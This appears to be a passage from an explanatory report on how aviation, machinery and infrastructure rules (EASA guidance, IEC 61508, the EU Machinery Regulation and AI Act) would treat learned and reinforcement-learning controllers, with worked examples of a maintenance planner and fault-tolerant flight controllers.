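Developers must declare the conditions in which the model will operate, and mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, describes this declaration as a substitute for tracing each output to a rule. Declaring these conditions is harder for fault handling, because a fault-tolerant controller is most valuable when the machine has left its normal conditions. A developer could declare thrust losses of up to 50%, as in MAVEN's training, but the approval would then not cover a loss of 60%,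 where MAVEN still saved many flights.

### What the aviation documents cover

In 2024, EASA said how far it would initially trust supervised learning, which trains a model on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. The table lists EASA's limits beside the usual failure-rate targets for large aeroplanes.

| Worst effect of a failure | Assurance level | Target rate per flight hour | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
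|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | A | 1 in a billion | No | No |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | No | No |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | Yes | No |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | Yes |

Reinforcement learning has no column because EASA left it for a later issue. EASA released a draft of that issue, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026, and announced that it covers reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", which does not require a person to be present (EASA, 2026). The announcement does not mention learning in service. Comments closed on 12 August. A final version would still be guidance with no legal force, though developers could use it in discussions with EASA.

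EASA's formal rule proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It was open for comment from November 2025 to March 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, it also excludes online learning and any system whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to particular fields such as airworthiness, but it was not among the recent entries on EASA's consultation list in July 2026.

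The industry standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is still a draft. The 2025 presentation gave a publication target of June 2026, but the European working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026. According to the presentation, the first issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and then stay fixed, and only up to level C. A second issue is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning. As a first step, the working group is due to report on 30 June 2027 on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

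The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It recommends starting with low-risk uses. Because the roadmap is a plan for future work, it does not specify which tests a reinforcement learning controller must pass.

The first approvals will probably be for systems that warn pilots but don't fly the aircraft. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected runway-overrun alerts to be approved first, followed by traffic detection.

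### Machinery and industrial plants

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among software techniques and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. It gives the same rating to dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself while running. A developer may still use either technique after justifying it to the assessor, but in practice few would choose to.

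ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, takes a more flexible view. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: existing safety standards are enough.
- Class II: existing standards leave gaps, but other known methods can fill them.
- Class III: no known set of methods is enough.

The report also distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that runs alongside one. A small frozen network with a complete proof might reach Class II, while a large policy that keeps learning would probably belong in Class III. The report is advisory, so a good classification does not amount to approval.

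The EU's Machinery Regulation becomes binding on 20 January 2027 and covers equipment such as pumps and wind turbines. If a safety function uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must have an independent body assess it. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules during a learning phase if they could create a hazard. Machines with self-evolving control systems must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time.

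The wording leaves two points open to argument. The first is whether the special rules apply to a network that learned in a simulator and then stays frozen. A manufacturer could argue that they do not, because the network no longer evolves, but a cautious one would ask the assessment body before relying on that reading. The second is what counts as a "safety function". If a learned controller chooses the speed of a pump while a separate conventional switch stops it when it overheats, the switch performs the safety function, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to build machines that way.

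### Power grids and other infrastructure

The EU's AI Act classifies any AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water as high-risk. Its introductory text describes these components as directly protecting the infrastructure or people, but not being necessary for the system to function. It lists water pressure monitors as an example.

A grid-switching agent is harder to classify. It seems to be a safety component because it protects lines from overload, but an operator who used it every day to relieve congestion might also need it to run the grid. A maintenance planner for the same grid would usually fall outside the class unless a mistake could directly endanger someone.

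Amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for safety components in infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that fall under listed EU product laws. For aviation, EASA (2026) explains in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that the AI Act instead amends the EU's basic aviation law, which EASA must apply together with its own safety rules.

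The duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The Act does not ban learning in service. Changes to the system do not trigger a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. For the cooling plant, a provider could declare that one weight will stay between 0.4 and 0.5, the range already proved safe.

In December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published cybersecurity guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep a person responsible for safety decisions and to make sure the plant can fall back to a safe state without the AI. The guidance is voluntary and sets no test that a learned controller could pass to be given more authority.

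### An advisory maintenance planner

A planner that recommends when to inspect aircraft engines is the easiest kind of system to get approved. EASA classes AI that helps people decide as Level 1, and its 2024 concept paper gives the example of a model that helps schedule corrosion inspections. In its conference paper, EASA adds that a tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

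The developer would have to state which engines and decisions the planner covers, show that its data represent them, and monitor whether its predictions get worse over time. The operator would have to show that a person really checks the planner's output. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much.

Checking only the planner's recommendations can also miss its most dangerous mistakes. If the planner lists ten engines for inspection, an engineer can examine all ten, but the worn engine may be one that the planner left off. An independent check therefore has to include engines that are not on the list. A simpler protection is to let the planner bring inspections forward but never delay them past the limits in the approved maintenance programme. A bad recommendation would then mostly waste money, although the operator would give up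 the savings from longer intervals.

If the operator relies on the planner without checking it, EASA expects the planner to be qualified in proportion to the risk. No final standard yet describes how to qualify a planner trained by reinforcement learning.

### A frozen flight controller

Suppose a manufacturer wants to install a policy like Dally and van Kampen's, which flew a simulated business jet after several failures. A controller with full authority over the control surfaces could crash the aircraft, so it needs level A. Level A is beyond EASA's 2024 limit and the draft standard even for a controller trained by supervised learning, and the use of reinforcement learning is a further obstacle.

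The manufacturer would need to show that:

- the reward function and simulator match the safety requirements
- the policy works for every combination of speed, weight and declared fault
- the compiled network behaves like the one that passed the tests
- the aircraft remains safe if the policy gives a wrong command

A conventional safety filter or backup controller could supply much of the evidence for the last item, but it must also work on the damaged aircraft. EASA's 2024 guidance rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside the AI part of the system, so the manufacturer would have to put the filter outside that part, certify it by conventional methods, and persuade EASA that it limits the harm the policy can do. That might work for a policy that makes small corrections, but it would be much harder for one that must make large, unusual movements to save a damaged aircraft.

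European rules for medium-risk drone flights let operators base their safety argument on the risk of the particular operation, so an unproven controller may be acceptable where a crash would hurt nobody, such as when a small drone flies over empty ground.

### A controller that learns in flight

Approval applies to a fixed design, but a controller that keeps learning soon differs from the approved version. The draft standard treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and unqualified. EASA's rule proposal and the first issue of the industry standard both exclude online learning, so controllers that use it have no accepted route to routine passenger service. Authorities can still permit research flights, such as those on the Cessna Citation, under restricted conditions.

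A future application would have to cover the learning process as well as the starting policy. It could rely on a proved parameter range, like the cooling plant's, and a conventional monitor that stops learning when the data become unreliable. The manufacturer would also have to show that the controller can learn fast enough after a fault without making dangerous movements to collect data.

The rules for machinery and infrastructure leave more room than those for aircraft for a controller that learns within fixed bounds. The Machinery Regulation forbids only hazardous changes, and the AI Act allows changes specified in advance. A controller would not be approved under either law on the grounds that it might learn something useful from unforeseen damage.

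### Do the rules block useful safety functions?

Critics of strict rules can argue that they could keep out a learned controller that prevents more crashes than it causes. In an invented example, an aircraft suffers a normally fatal fault once in a million flight hours. A learned controller saves nine out of ten of those flights, but it also malfunctions on a healthy aircraft and causes a crash once in ten million hours. Overall, the crash rate falls from one in a million hours to one in five million. But an authority that judged the controller only by the harm it does would refuse it, because it causes crashes at 100 times the usual limit for a catastrophic failure.

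EASA has started to address this. According to mefby, its Proposed Issue 03 would let a system with a proven "net safety benefit" qualify at one assurance level lower if a special board approves. This reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, so it would not help this controller.

The case for caution is that nobody knows the numbers in the example. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 30 million hours without a crash to show that the controller crashes a healthy aircraft less than once in ten million hours. The claim that it saves nine flights in ten would probably come from simulated faults that the designers chose. Large aeroplanes must already survive any single failure, so the remaining fatal faults tend to be unusual combinations of failures, which are the hardest to simulate.

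Mefby also describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs without acting on the aircraft while engineers record its decisions. The recordings could show how often the controller would disturb a healthy aircraft but, like the plant logs used for offline training, would provide little evidence about serious faults.

A more promising design would keep the learned controller disconnected until a conventional detector confirmed a fault that the normal controls could not handle. Protecting healthy aircraft would then depend mostly on the detector, and engineers already know how to certify one. Showing with 95% confidence that the controller saves at least nine flights in ten would take 29 successes in a row. Researchers could run those tests with real drones, although the result would hold only for the mix of faults they tested. For an airliner, they would still depend on simulation, and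 the current documents make no allowance for the fact that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed.
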